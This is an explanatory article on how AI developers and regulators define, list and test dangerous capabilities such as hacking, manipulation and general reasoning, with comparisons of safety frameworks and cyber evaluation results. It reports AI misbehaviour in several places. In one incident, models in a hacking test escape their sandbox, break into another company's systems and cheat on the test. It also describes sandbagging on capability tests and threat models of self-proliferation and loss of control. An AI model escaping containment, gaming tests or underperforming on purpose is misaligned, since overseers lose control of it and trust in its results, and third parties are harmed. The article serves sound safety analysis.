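# Dangerous AI capabilities: hacking, manipulation and abstract reasoning

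## What makes an ability of an AI system dangerous

In AI safety research, a dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that could contribute substantially to severe, large-scale harm. The usual examples are hacking, manipulating people and helping to make weapons. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., 2023) sets the threshold for severity at tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or serious disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states.

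Before a developer releases a new model, someone must judge what harm it could enable. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the European Union's AI Act, commit to a full risk assessment at least before they place a model on the market. Much of the testing takes place inside the companies that build the models, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (November 2026). The article adds that testing has become harder because newer models carry out tasks in many steps and use outside tools, so a risk may not show in the answer to any single question. In the same month, Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* relayed a report by the news site Axios that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, two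 leading developers, feared their most advanced internal models could become too capable to release safely.

### Language models, reasoning models and agents

A language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text until it can produce text of its own, including answers, translations and computer code. During training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside a network to reduce errors in its output. Developers do not program the model's abilities by hand. Shevlane and colleagues note that new abilities, some of them harmful, have appeared without developers intending or foreseeing them. Someone therefore has to examine the finished model to find them.

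A reasoning model is a language model trained further to work through a problem at length before it answers. It generates intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, so each answer takes more computing power. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it drowns. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and forced the clues to fit. A reasoning model considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before it chose coffee beans.

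An AI agent is a system that acts over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent asked to repair a program can open the files, change the code, run it, read the error message and try again, with little or no human help. Developers usually build agents by adding software to a model. Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing a model both with and without such additions, because the model alone and the finished product may have different abilities.

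### Capability, tendency and access

Much confusion about dangerous AI comes from failing to distinguish between what a system can do, what it tends to do and what people have connected it to.

A capability is what a system can do when someone prompts and equips it well, whether or not it tends to do it. A poor test can miss an ability that the system has. Shevlane and colleagues recall that the language model GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out its intermediate steps significantly improved its performance, with no change to the model itself. Assessors call the effort to bring out a system's best performance "elicitation", and a low score means little unless one knows how much elicitation went into the test.

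Researchers call a tendency a propensity. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the word for systematic patterns in a model's behaviour, such as biases or personality-like traits, and gives them a different mathematical treatment from abilities. In the standard logistic model of ability, the chance of success on a task is 1/(1 + e^(b − θ)), where θ is the system's ability and b is the task's difficulty, so the chance is one half when the two are equal and rises with ability. A tendency can be too strong as well as too weak, so each task gets a lower and an upper bound, and the system should succeed only if its tendency falls between them. For example, a reckless system and a timid one both fail on a task that calls for moderate caution.

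*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to 28 tendencies, including risk aversion, the need for power and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of answering as an expert without the necessary information. The paper reports that, in earlier work with the same method, measuring ultracrepidarianism helped predict scores on tests where half the questions can't be answered from the supplied passage. Two models might read equally well but score differently on such tests because one of them guesses. The scales are still rough. Romero and colleagues had one language model write test items for a chosen range of a tendency and another estimate the range without seeing the label. The two ranges matched exactly on 30.5% of 8,374 items, and were within one level of each other at both ends on 83.2%.

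Access covers the connections, resources and permissions that people give a system. Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent with access to cloud computing could set up new computing resources, while a customer service chatbot could not. This would be true even if the same model ran both. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) notes that a model that will have internet access can do more, including more harm, and so probably needs stricter evaluation. Access and capability are not wholly independent, because any statement about what a system can do assumes certain tools and a certain amount of computing power, which the assessor should specify.

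Misalignment is a tendency to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions. If a thief asks a model for a way into a hospital's computer network and the model supplies one that works, the model has done what its user wanted, and it is dangerous. A model with no skill at hacking that breaks an office rule about spreadsheet layout to finish a job sooner is misaligned but close to harmless. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, also separates capability from tendency.

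Whether a system is aligned depends on whose intentions count, and Bengio and colleagues allow for those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Shevlane and colleagues say a test of alignment should check, among other things, that a model resists malicious users, so an assistant that willingly helps a thief would fail. Ability and alignment are still separate, because a model that refuses to help the thief may have the skill anyway, and someone may find a way around the refusal.

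In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test of hacking skill had got out of their isolated testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, which CSIS summarises, the models exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. They had both the skill to break in and a tendency to pursue a good score by unauthorised means. The testing environment was meant to block outside access, but the models used the skill being tested to get it. Restricting access is therefore a weaker safeguard for hacking than for most other abilities.

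As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues suggest that assessors treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it is misaligned. The rule is cautious because an assessor who relied on a model's good tendencies would need assurance that they hold across a very wide range of settings, and Shevlane and colleagues expect tests of alignment to be the hardest to build. According to a summary by the law firm BCLP, an appendix to the European code of practice also lists capabilities, such as offensive hacking, separately from propensities, such as "lawlessness", as sources of risk.

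An assessor has to consider a model's tendencies while measuring its capabilities, because a tendency can hide a capability. In some experiments that Bengio and colleagues describe, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. This behaviour is known as sandbagging.

### From a skill to a harm

Assessors judge whether an ability is dangerous by using a threat model, which sets out the steps by which a particular actor could use the ability to cause a specific harm. For example, a criminal gang with money but no good programmers might obtain a model that can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. The gang could use it to enter a hospital's network and lock the patient records until the hospital pays. An assessor can check each step, including whether the model can find such flaws and whether the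 gang could do the rest.

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) uses the term "threat model" more broadly. It defines a catastrophic threat model as a rigorous exploration of particular mechanisms by which AI could lead to catastrophe. In the one it examines, harms such as disinformation and the concentration of wealth and power make one another worse until together they cause or amount to a catastrophe. This process would be hard to detect by testing one model's skills.

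Most of the relevant abilities are dual-use, meaning that they can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The hospital's own technicians could use the gang's model to find the same flaws and repair them. CSIS reports that after the intrusion of July 2026, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days. Deleting every ability that could do harm would therefore sacrifice a good deal of protection and research. The European Commission's chapter encourages methods that reduce biological risks without unduly weakening useful biomedical abilities, but notes that such precision takes more technical effort.

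Uplift is the amount by which an AI system raises an actor's chance of success above what the actor could manage without it. CSIS illustrates it with a ladder and a gate. The ladder represents everything the actor can draw on, including expertise, money, materials and staff, and AI may add missing rungs. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for that actor, and its height represents how hard the harm is to achieve, not how severe it would be. Advice on enriching uranium could help a state that already has nuclear engineers and industrial plant, but a private person with the same advice would still lack centrifuges and uranium. On this view, a skill becomes dangerous when it materially weakens an obstacle on a credible path to harm. It becomes significantly dangerous when it lets more people cause the harm, or makes the harm much faster, larger, more reliable or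 easier to hide.

A figure for uplift is meaningful only if the assessor specifies who is using the model, what outcome is measured and what the model is compared with. In one study that CSIS cites, nonexperts using an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. If one in ten of the internet group had succeeded, about one in three would have succeeded with the model. A laboratory trial with 153 participants, which used models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing the multistage work. The results are compatible because writing a protocol and completing the laboratory work are different outcomes. Shevlane and colleagues observe that the user, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply abilities that a model lacks.

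A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. Companies that sign the European code define their own tiers of risk, describe the safeguards each tier would require, and estimate when one of their models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. The AI Act also uses a cruder measure, the amount of computation used in training, and presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses systemic risk. The chairs of the group that drafted the relevant chapter of the code warned that hundreds of models might exceed that threshold within a few years, although they had written the obligations with only 5 to 15 companies in mind. A capability threshold tracks danger more closely, but it requires a test, and designing one requires first specifying which capability to look for.

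### Specific skills and general reasoning

It is fairly easy to say what makes hacking and manipulation dangerous, because they are specific skills with recognisable uses. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that both are among the risks that signatories of the European code must always assess. Abstract reasoning, by contrast, is a general ability. It means finding general patterns or rules and drawing conclusions from them that were not stated in the data, and it has its own tests, separate from those for hacking or persuasion. Chemists use it to explain unexpected measurements, mathematicians to look for proofs, and tax advisers to look for loopholes.

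Shevlane and colleagues leave many "generically useful capabilities", such as browsing the internet and understanding text, off their list of dangerous ones, although they grant that these could be relevant to harm. Nearly every language model would meet a threshold for understanding text, so the threshold wouldn't help an assessor decide which models to worry about. But even their own list doesn't clearly separate specific abilities from general ones. It includes long-term planning across many domains, and its weapons category includes the ability to make scientific discoveries that unlock new weapons.

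The specific skills may also come from general ability. In *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that hacking would "come naturally" to AI systems as they became better at learning, understanding and problem-solving. He included the hacking of economic, social and political systems as well as computers. If he is right, a developer who improves a model's reasoning for the sake of science may also improve its hacking without trying to.

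Abstract reasoning is arguably riskier than hacking, manipulation or help with weapons because its harms are harder to foresee. An assessor can write a threat model for hacking today. The method of attack may be new, but the harm is familiar, since someone gets into a system and then steals, alters or disables something. Defenders know roughly what to protect, and developers can decide in advance which safeguards each level of skill requires. The harm from general reasoning depends on what the system discovers. It could draw a dangerous conclusion from existing data that nobody has drawn before, and no one can write a threat model for that. At the extreme, a breakthrough could make possible something that experts had thought out of reach and had probably seen no need to prepare for.

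Shevlane and colleagues make a similar argument when they list unknown threat models as a limit of testing. They add that the difficulty will be greatest with highly capable models, which could find creative strategies, but they do not rank reasoning above other capabilities. The claim that reasoning is especially dangerous requires that enough undiscovered results could be found by reasoning about existing data, and that some of them cause harm before society can adjust. Most of the discoveries need not be harmful, and the same ability could also produce medicines.

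The opposing view is that narrow expertise can be enough to cause a disaster, since a system that only finds and exploits software flaws could cripple a country's hospitals without discovering anything new. Its proponents also argue that discovery takes more than reasoning, because progress in the life sciences, as CSIS points out, generally depends on access to materials and laboratories, however well a model reasons over data.

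## Choosing which capabilities to list as dangerous

Assessors usually choose which dangerous capabilities to test for by working backward through a threat model. They name a severe harm and an actor who might cause it, find the step at which that actor currently fails, and ask whether the AI system would enable the actor to complete it. If it would, they add the capability that makes this possible to the list.

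Suppose the harm is an attack with a known pathogen and the actor is someone with basic scientific training. If a lack of expertise is the main thing stopping such people, a model that gives expert advice and helps when an experiment fails would count as dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out how the company handles severe risks, includes biological and chemical capabilities on these grounds. The procedure gives a different answer for nuclear weapons. OpenAI points out that the expertise needed for a working weapon is classified, and that a builder would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. It keeps nuclear capabilities among its "research categories", which it studies but has not yet set thresholds for.

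The procedure's weak point is identifying what stops the actor. In biology, current models probably remove much of the obstacle if it is knowledge, but may remove little of it if it is laboratory skill, as the trial with 153 participants suggested. Whether a model goes on the list could therefore depend on whose explanation of the obstacle the assessor accepts.

### Criteria for a listing

Almost any useful capability can help someone do harm. For example, a model that translates well helps a fraudster who writes bad English. Developers therefore add criteria, and OpenAI has five for the capabilities it tracks most closely: there must be an identifiable path from the capability to the harm; tests must closely track the potential for that harm; the harm must be severe; it must be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it at that scale or cost with the tools available in 2021; and it must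 be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It set this threshold high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document to meet Californian and European rules, which extends the definition to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. An attack on a chain of hospitals could easily meet the newer threshold but fall far short of the older one. A high threshold also excludes harms that build up from many smaller injuries, such as the polycrisis that Bales describes.

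Requiring uplift keeps the list from filling up with things that a library or a search engine already provides. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for new kinds of weapon. An old baseline helps assessors notice when small increases add up to a large one, which they could miss if they compared each model only with the one before it. The objection is that an old baseline no longer describes an attacker's real options. Someone who can't use one company's model can try another's, so withholding it may prevent very little. OpenAI allows for this by letting itself adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model without comparable protection. It must announce the change, judge that overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the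 rival.

The number of people who could use a skill matters. If only a state weapons laboratory can use it, few people could cause the harm, and other states may be able to deter them. But the number alone can mislead, because most people who could attempt an attack never would, and a few well-funded groups may be able to do far more damage than thousands of amateurs.

Speed is a criterion because a sudden harm leaves no time to correct course. One objection is that slow harms may be just as large, and people tend to notice them late. How far defences lag behind is harder to judge. An ability to find software flaws is less dangerous where owners install patches within days than where equipment goes years without an update. The ability is the same in both cases, so an assessor who takes defence into account has to study hospitals, software firms and health agencies as well as the model.

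OpenAI's requirement for a test is practical, but it biases the list towards harms that are easy to test for, which are not necessarily the worst.

### Expected harm: an invented example

Most of these criteria fit into one formula. The expected harm per year is N × a × s × D, where N is the number of actors, a is the chance that each makes an attempt, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from a success. The danger that an AI system adds is the expected harm with the system minus the expected harm without it.

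The figures below are invented and only show how the formula behaves. They compare many novices using a known weapon with a few well-funded teams developing a new one. In both cases the model makes success ten times as likely.

| Invented figures, per year | Novices, known weapon | Well-funded teams, new weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 1,000,000 | 50 |
| Chance that each makes an attempt | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50 |
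| Expected attempts | 10 | 1 |
| Chance of success without the model | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Chance of success with the model | 1% | 0.1% |
| Deaths per success | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths without the model | 10 | 100 |
| Expected deaths with the model | 100 | 1,000 |
| **Expected deaths added** | **90** | **900** |

With the model, some novice would succeed about once in ten years and some team about once in a thousand years, but the teams would still account for ten times as many added deaths. That ranking would reverse if the model also encouraged more novices to try. If one in 10,000 did, novices would add 990 deaths. If instead the original figures hold and the developer installs a filter, it might stop nine in ten novices from getting help but only half of the teams, which have the resources to look for ways round it. The novices would then add 9 deaths and the teams 450.

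Real numbers are hard to find. A trial with volunteers can estimate how much a model raises a novice's chance of success, but nobody can run such a trial on the invention of a new weapon, and the chance of that invention has the greatest effect on the total in this example. The average is also the same for a thousand deaths every year as for a million deaths once in a thousand years, though a government would probably treat the two differently.

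### The main lists compared

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew up an early list in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked which skills would let a system far more capable than humans gain control of the world, and named six "superpowers": intelligence amplification (making itself or other systems smarter), strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity.

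Shevlane and colleagues (2023) wanted to list capabilities that assessors could test for. They chose nine: hacking, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, developing AI, situational awareness and self-proliferation. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and whether it is being tested. Self-proliferation is a model's ability to copy itself and keep running outside its developer's control.

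The lists that companies and regulators use are shorter, partly because each entry commits somebody to testing and safeguards. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy sets thresholds for known and for novel chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and for automated research. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and AI research. It also covers, more tentatively, the kind of reasoning a model would need to undermine human control. The European code of practice specifies four risks: the same four classes of weapon, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

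| | Bostrom (2014) | Shevlane and colleagues (2023) | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | European code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Yes | Yes | Tracked | No separate threshold | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulating people | Yes | Yes, with deception and political strategy | Dropped in 2025 | No separate threshold | Added in 2025 | Yes |
| Weapons | Within technology research | Yes | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear under research | Biological and chemical | Yes | Yes |
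| AI research | Intelligence amplification | Yes | Tracked | Yes | Yes | No separate entry |
| Planning and strategy | Yes | Yes | Long-range autonomy, under research | Within misaligned AI | No separate entry | No separate entry |
| Escaping control | No separate entry | Situational awareness, self-proliferation | Under research | Within misaligned AI | Tentative | Yes |
| Economic productivity | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |

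The entries include capabilities such as hacking, outcomes such as loss of control, and situations. Anthropic's entry on misaligned AI describes a situation in which people rely heavily on a system and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and the system has at least a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. Anthropic expects this to arise first inside AI companies, where a model could influence the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety. Testing a model's skills cannot establish that this situation exists, because it depends partly on the access people give the model.

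The later lists no longer include economic productivity, probably because it is what customers pay for. Anthropic's policy also has no threshold for hacking, which is more surprising. The company reserves the policy for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and deals with other concerns through its rules for users and its research on social effects.

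### The dispute over persuasion

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, written for Fortune, that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own list.

OpenAI gave a narrower explanation. It said that persuasion did not fit its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It continued to forbid the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, to investigate influence operations, and to support laws on marking the origin of AI-generated content. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 added that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand. This argument has some merit, because the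 success of an influence campaign depends on its accounts, its audience and what other people are saying, and a test of one conversation captures little of that. A company that monitors its own service can notice when a thousand accounts start asking for variations on the same political message.

Google DeepMind's threshold covers a different danger: a model that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings over the course of interacting with them, and could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm as a result. The company said the addition puts its research on the mechanisms of manipulation into practice, so it evidently thinks assessors can learn something useful before a model is released.

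The two companies are partly talking about different things. OpenAI's reasons apply best to propaganda, which existed long before AI and which many institutions already try to counter. They apply less well to the level OpenAI had once called Critical, at which a model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that no response by society could cope with such a model, and that companies should track a risk long before it becomes a problem, since that is the purpose of such a framework.

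The critics have the better argument here. A model with that power could manipulate an official who controls weapons or a bank's payment system, and the damage could be severe and sudden. Monitoring would come too late if the first success caused the harm, and it wouldn't help if someone stole the model and ran it elsewhere. OpenAI could also have taken a middle course by making persuasion a research category, as it did with nuclear weapons.

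Because of European rules, OpenAI has since started to cover manipulation again. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* includes harmful manipulation alongside hacking, weapons and loss of control. The framework sets tiers of increasing capability for the other three but not for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory".

### How developers word their thresholds

A threshold usually specifies an actor, a degree of help, a baseline and an outcome. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it opens a new route with no ready precedent. OpenAI requires safeguards before the release of any model that reaches either level, and also during development if the model is Critical. It has committed to halting further development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards for that stage.

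In biology and chemistry, a model is rated High if it can give novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. A model is rated Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat with laboratory equipment and no human intervention.

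Anthropic's equivalents are CB-1 and CB-2. A model meets CB-1 if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to create or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers novel weapons whose consequences could be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and staff who recently earned doctorates at leading universities. A model meets CB-2 if it lets this team do what would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. Anthropic (2026) reworded this threshold in May to better match the threat it had in mind.

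Small differences in wording can change whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's High level covers only creating the threat, while CB-1 includes using it, so a model might cross one and not the other. Words such as "meaningful" and "significantly" also require judgement, and Anthropic concedes that it can't yet say in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI starts with automated tests, and experts may then investigate further. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do.

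Both companies have treated models as if they had crossed the lower biological threshold, at first because they could not show otherwise. Anthropic introduced a set of protections called ASL-3 with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025 by rating ChatGPT agent "High" in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. A "High" rating in biology may therefore mean only that the company could not rule out the danger.

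Anthropic promises to maintain or strengthen the ASL-3 protections, which include automatic filters on dangerous requests and measures to prevent theft of the model. For CB-2, it plans protections at least as strong across a wider range of uses. It recommends that the whole industry adopt stronger safeguards that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to get past reliably, but says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. It argues that if one company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

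OpenAI's thresholds are due for revision. In April 2025 the company expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, announced that one had reached Critical in cybersecurity. By then the break-in at Hugging Face had led the company to promise changes. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said a broader approach was needed because of that incident and early evidence about Astra. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that work on a framework for the new practices was still under way.

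According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), models must pass a safety review before they move from research to internal use and again before release, and the company now considers it responsible to train its most advanced models without live internet access. The April 2025 version of the framework still appears to be the latest published text, and CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* shows that OpenAI was still using the framework's labels in November. So far OpenAI has changed when safeguards apply but has kept the same list of dangerous capabilities.

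### General reasoning and AI research

None of these lists names general reasoning as a dangerous capability. It would be hard to include under OpenAI's criteria, because it has no threat model of its own and no test tied to a particular harm.

The upper thresholds do cover discovery, but only in fields that are already listed. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in biology by helping an expert develop a new kind of threat, and it can reach Critical in hacking by devising new attack strategies. OpenAI says that novel cyber operations generally pose the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and scarce. CB-2 likewise concerns weapons that do not yet exist.

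The ability to do AI research is a broader substitute. Bostrom argued that a system skilled at amplifying intelligence could use that skill to acquire the other superpowers. Anthropic similarly says that automating AI research could cause all the other threats on its list "(and more)" to develop very quickly. OpenAI gave self-improvement its own category because a rapid acceleration would be hard to track and its consequences hard to predict. People give much the same reasons for worrying about abstract reasoning.

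The thresholds for AI research are based on whether AI can do researchers' jobs and how much it speeds up progress. OpenAI's Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or a model generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold requires either models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or a doubling in the rate of AI progress that plausibly owes much to automation. Doubling the rate here means making two normal years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective computing power grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9. At twice that rate, it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 in a year.

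Even so, it is difficult to judge whether the threshold has been met. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold for new models was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than the company would like. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company later admitted it had not always noticed a significant acceleration immediately. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic declared in November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

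AI research is clearly an incomplete test of general reasoning. Anthropic defines its category to include any field in which fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power, and mentions energy, robotics and weapons development. For now the company tests only AI research, because that field probably suits current systems best and is easier to assess. But a system could discover something dangerous in chemistry or mathematics without making AI research any faster. A system might also speed up AI research without much talent for abstraction, since much of the work consists of running experiments and fixing code.

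OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) comes closer to a threshold for general ability. It suggests that developers base shared thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations, and calls perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ". News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) explains that perplexity measures how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. It is e raised to the power of the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to each piece that actually came next, so a lower perplexity means better predictions. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing blindly among ten options.

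A threshold of this kind wouldn't need a threat model, so it could apply to a system whose discoveries nobody can foresee. But it wouldn't indicate what the system might discover, and OpenAI wants developers to pass the first threshold by showing that they can monitor the model. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that outsiders can't verify the perplexity values OpenAI has published. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values are hard to compare between laboratories and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at solving hard problems while its perplexity hardly changed.

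## Measuring hacking skill

Most lists of dangerous capabilities include hacking because so much depends on software and the same programs run in so many places. A flaw in one widely used product can expose hospitals, banks and power companies at once, and an attack takes almost no effort to copy once somebody has written it. In late 2026 an AI-powered hack disabled some online services of the UK's Department for Work and Pensions for days, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

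Hacking is also unusually easy to train. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a program can check the result. A program can usually detect at once whether a break-in worked, so a developer can run huge numbers of practice attempts without paying anyone to mark them. Persuasion is harder to train this way because someone has to find out whether a person changed their mind.

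An attack on an organisation usually has several stages. The attacker studies the target, finds a way in, gains wider permissions, moves between machines, and finally steals, alters or disables something, while trying to avoid detection. An AI system may be very good at one stage and very bad at the next, so tests of single skills can give quite different results from tests of whole attacks.

### Questions and puzzles

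The simplest test is a set of questions about computer security, which requires few resources to run. A low score suggests that a model lacks basic knowledge, but a high score is weak evidence of hacking skill, because a model may be able to describe a weakness without being able to exploit it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, began in 2023 by questioning models in conversation and moved to harder tests as the models improved.

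In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the assessor hides a piece of text (the "flag") in a deliberately weak system, and the model has to break in and retrieve it. Success shows that the model can carry out a technique. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time. The technology news site The Decoder reports that all leading models have fully solved the easy puzzles since at least February 2026, so these puzzles no longer distinguish between them.

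The weakness of these puzzles is that they always have a solution, while a real attacker may spend weeks on a target without finding a usable flaw. Each puzzle is also short and self-contained, so it doesn't test whether a model can keep track of a long operation.

### Unknown flaws in real software

Tests on real software don't guarantee that there is a solution to find, because nobody has planted one. The most valuable find is a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maintainers haven't fixed because they don't know about it.

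ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, is an intermediate case. It uses 41 real, already known flaws in V8, the component that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets in turning each into a working attack. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the security company Socket, notes that the benchmark supplies the flaws, their fixes and debugging tools. A perfect score therefore doesn't show that Astra could break into any browser it came across.

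Other tests require the model to discover more for itself. Irregular, a security company that evaluated Astra with OpenAI, uses a suite called FrontierCyber, which is based on real systems. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). In expert-led assessments, OpenAI also tested Astra on a browser and an operating system that both had extra protection against attack. Astra found previously unknown flaws in each and combined them into working attacks. In the browser attack, opening a single file let the attacker run commands on the computer.

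Results like these are good evidence of hacking skill, because nobody planted the flaws and the model had no published answer to remember. But to break into a company, an attacker with a working attack on one program must still deliver it and find a way through the network. Failures are also hard to interpret, because the software may contain no flaw that anybody could have found.

### A simulated network in 32 steps

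Assessors use simulated networks, called cyber ranges, to test whether an AI can carry out a whole attack. In AISI's range "The Last Ones", an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10.

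Suppose all 32 steps were equally hard and independent. If the chance of success at each step is p, the chance of finishing is p^32. A completion rate of 30% then implies that p = 0.3^(1/32), or about 96.3%, and a rate of 60% implies about 98.4%. This gain of about two percentage points in the success rate at each step would double the number of completed attacks.

| Success at each step | Attempts that finish all 32 |
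|---|---|
| 90% | 3% |
| 96.3% | 30% |
| 98.4% | 60% |
| 99.7% | 90% |

A model that succeeds at nine steps in ten would score well on a set of puzzles but would almost never finish the range. After a modest improvement, it would finish most of the time, so anyone who watches only for completed attacks will get little warning.

The real steps are not equally hard. Under the same assumptions, a model that finishes 30% of attempts would complete about 18 steps per attempt on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22, so its failures probably came later than those assumptions imply. A model in the range can also retry, so "success at a step" means getting past it before the budget runs out.

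Ten attempts are a small sample. A result of 3 in 10 is compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the difference between the two checkpoints could be luck. The newer checkpoint was probably better, though, because it also finished 3 of 10 attempts at "Cooling Tower", an industrial equipment range that the earlier checkpoint had failed to complete.

These ranges show that a model can plan and sustain a long operation. They are much weaker evidence of how it would perform against a well-defended organisation, because the ranges have no active defenders and do not penalise a model for setting off alarms. AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack such an organisation.

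### How fast the skill is growing

AISI also estimates time horizons for hacking. It assigns each task the time an expert would need, then estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing by a factor of about 2.8 a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or a factor of about 5.9 a year. Results from METR, a research organisation that measures time horizons in software engineering, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than AISI's trend predicted. AISI couldn't tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

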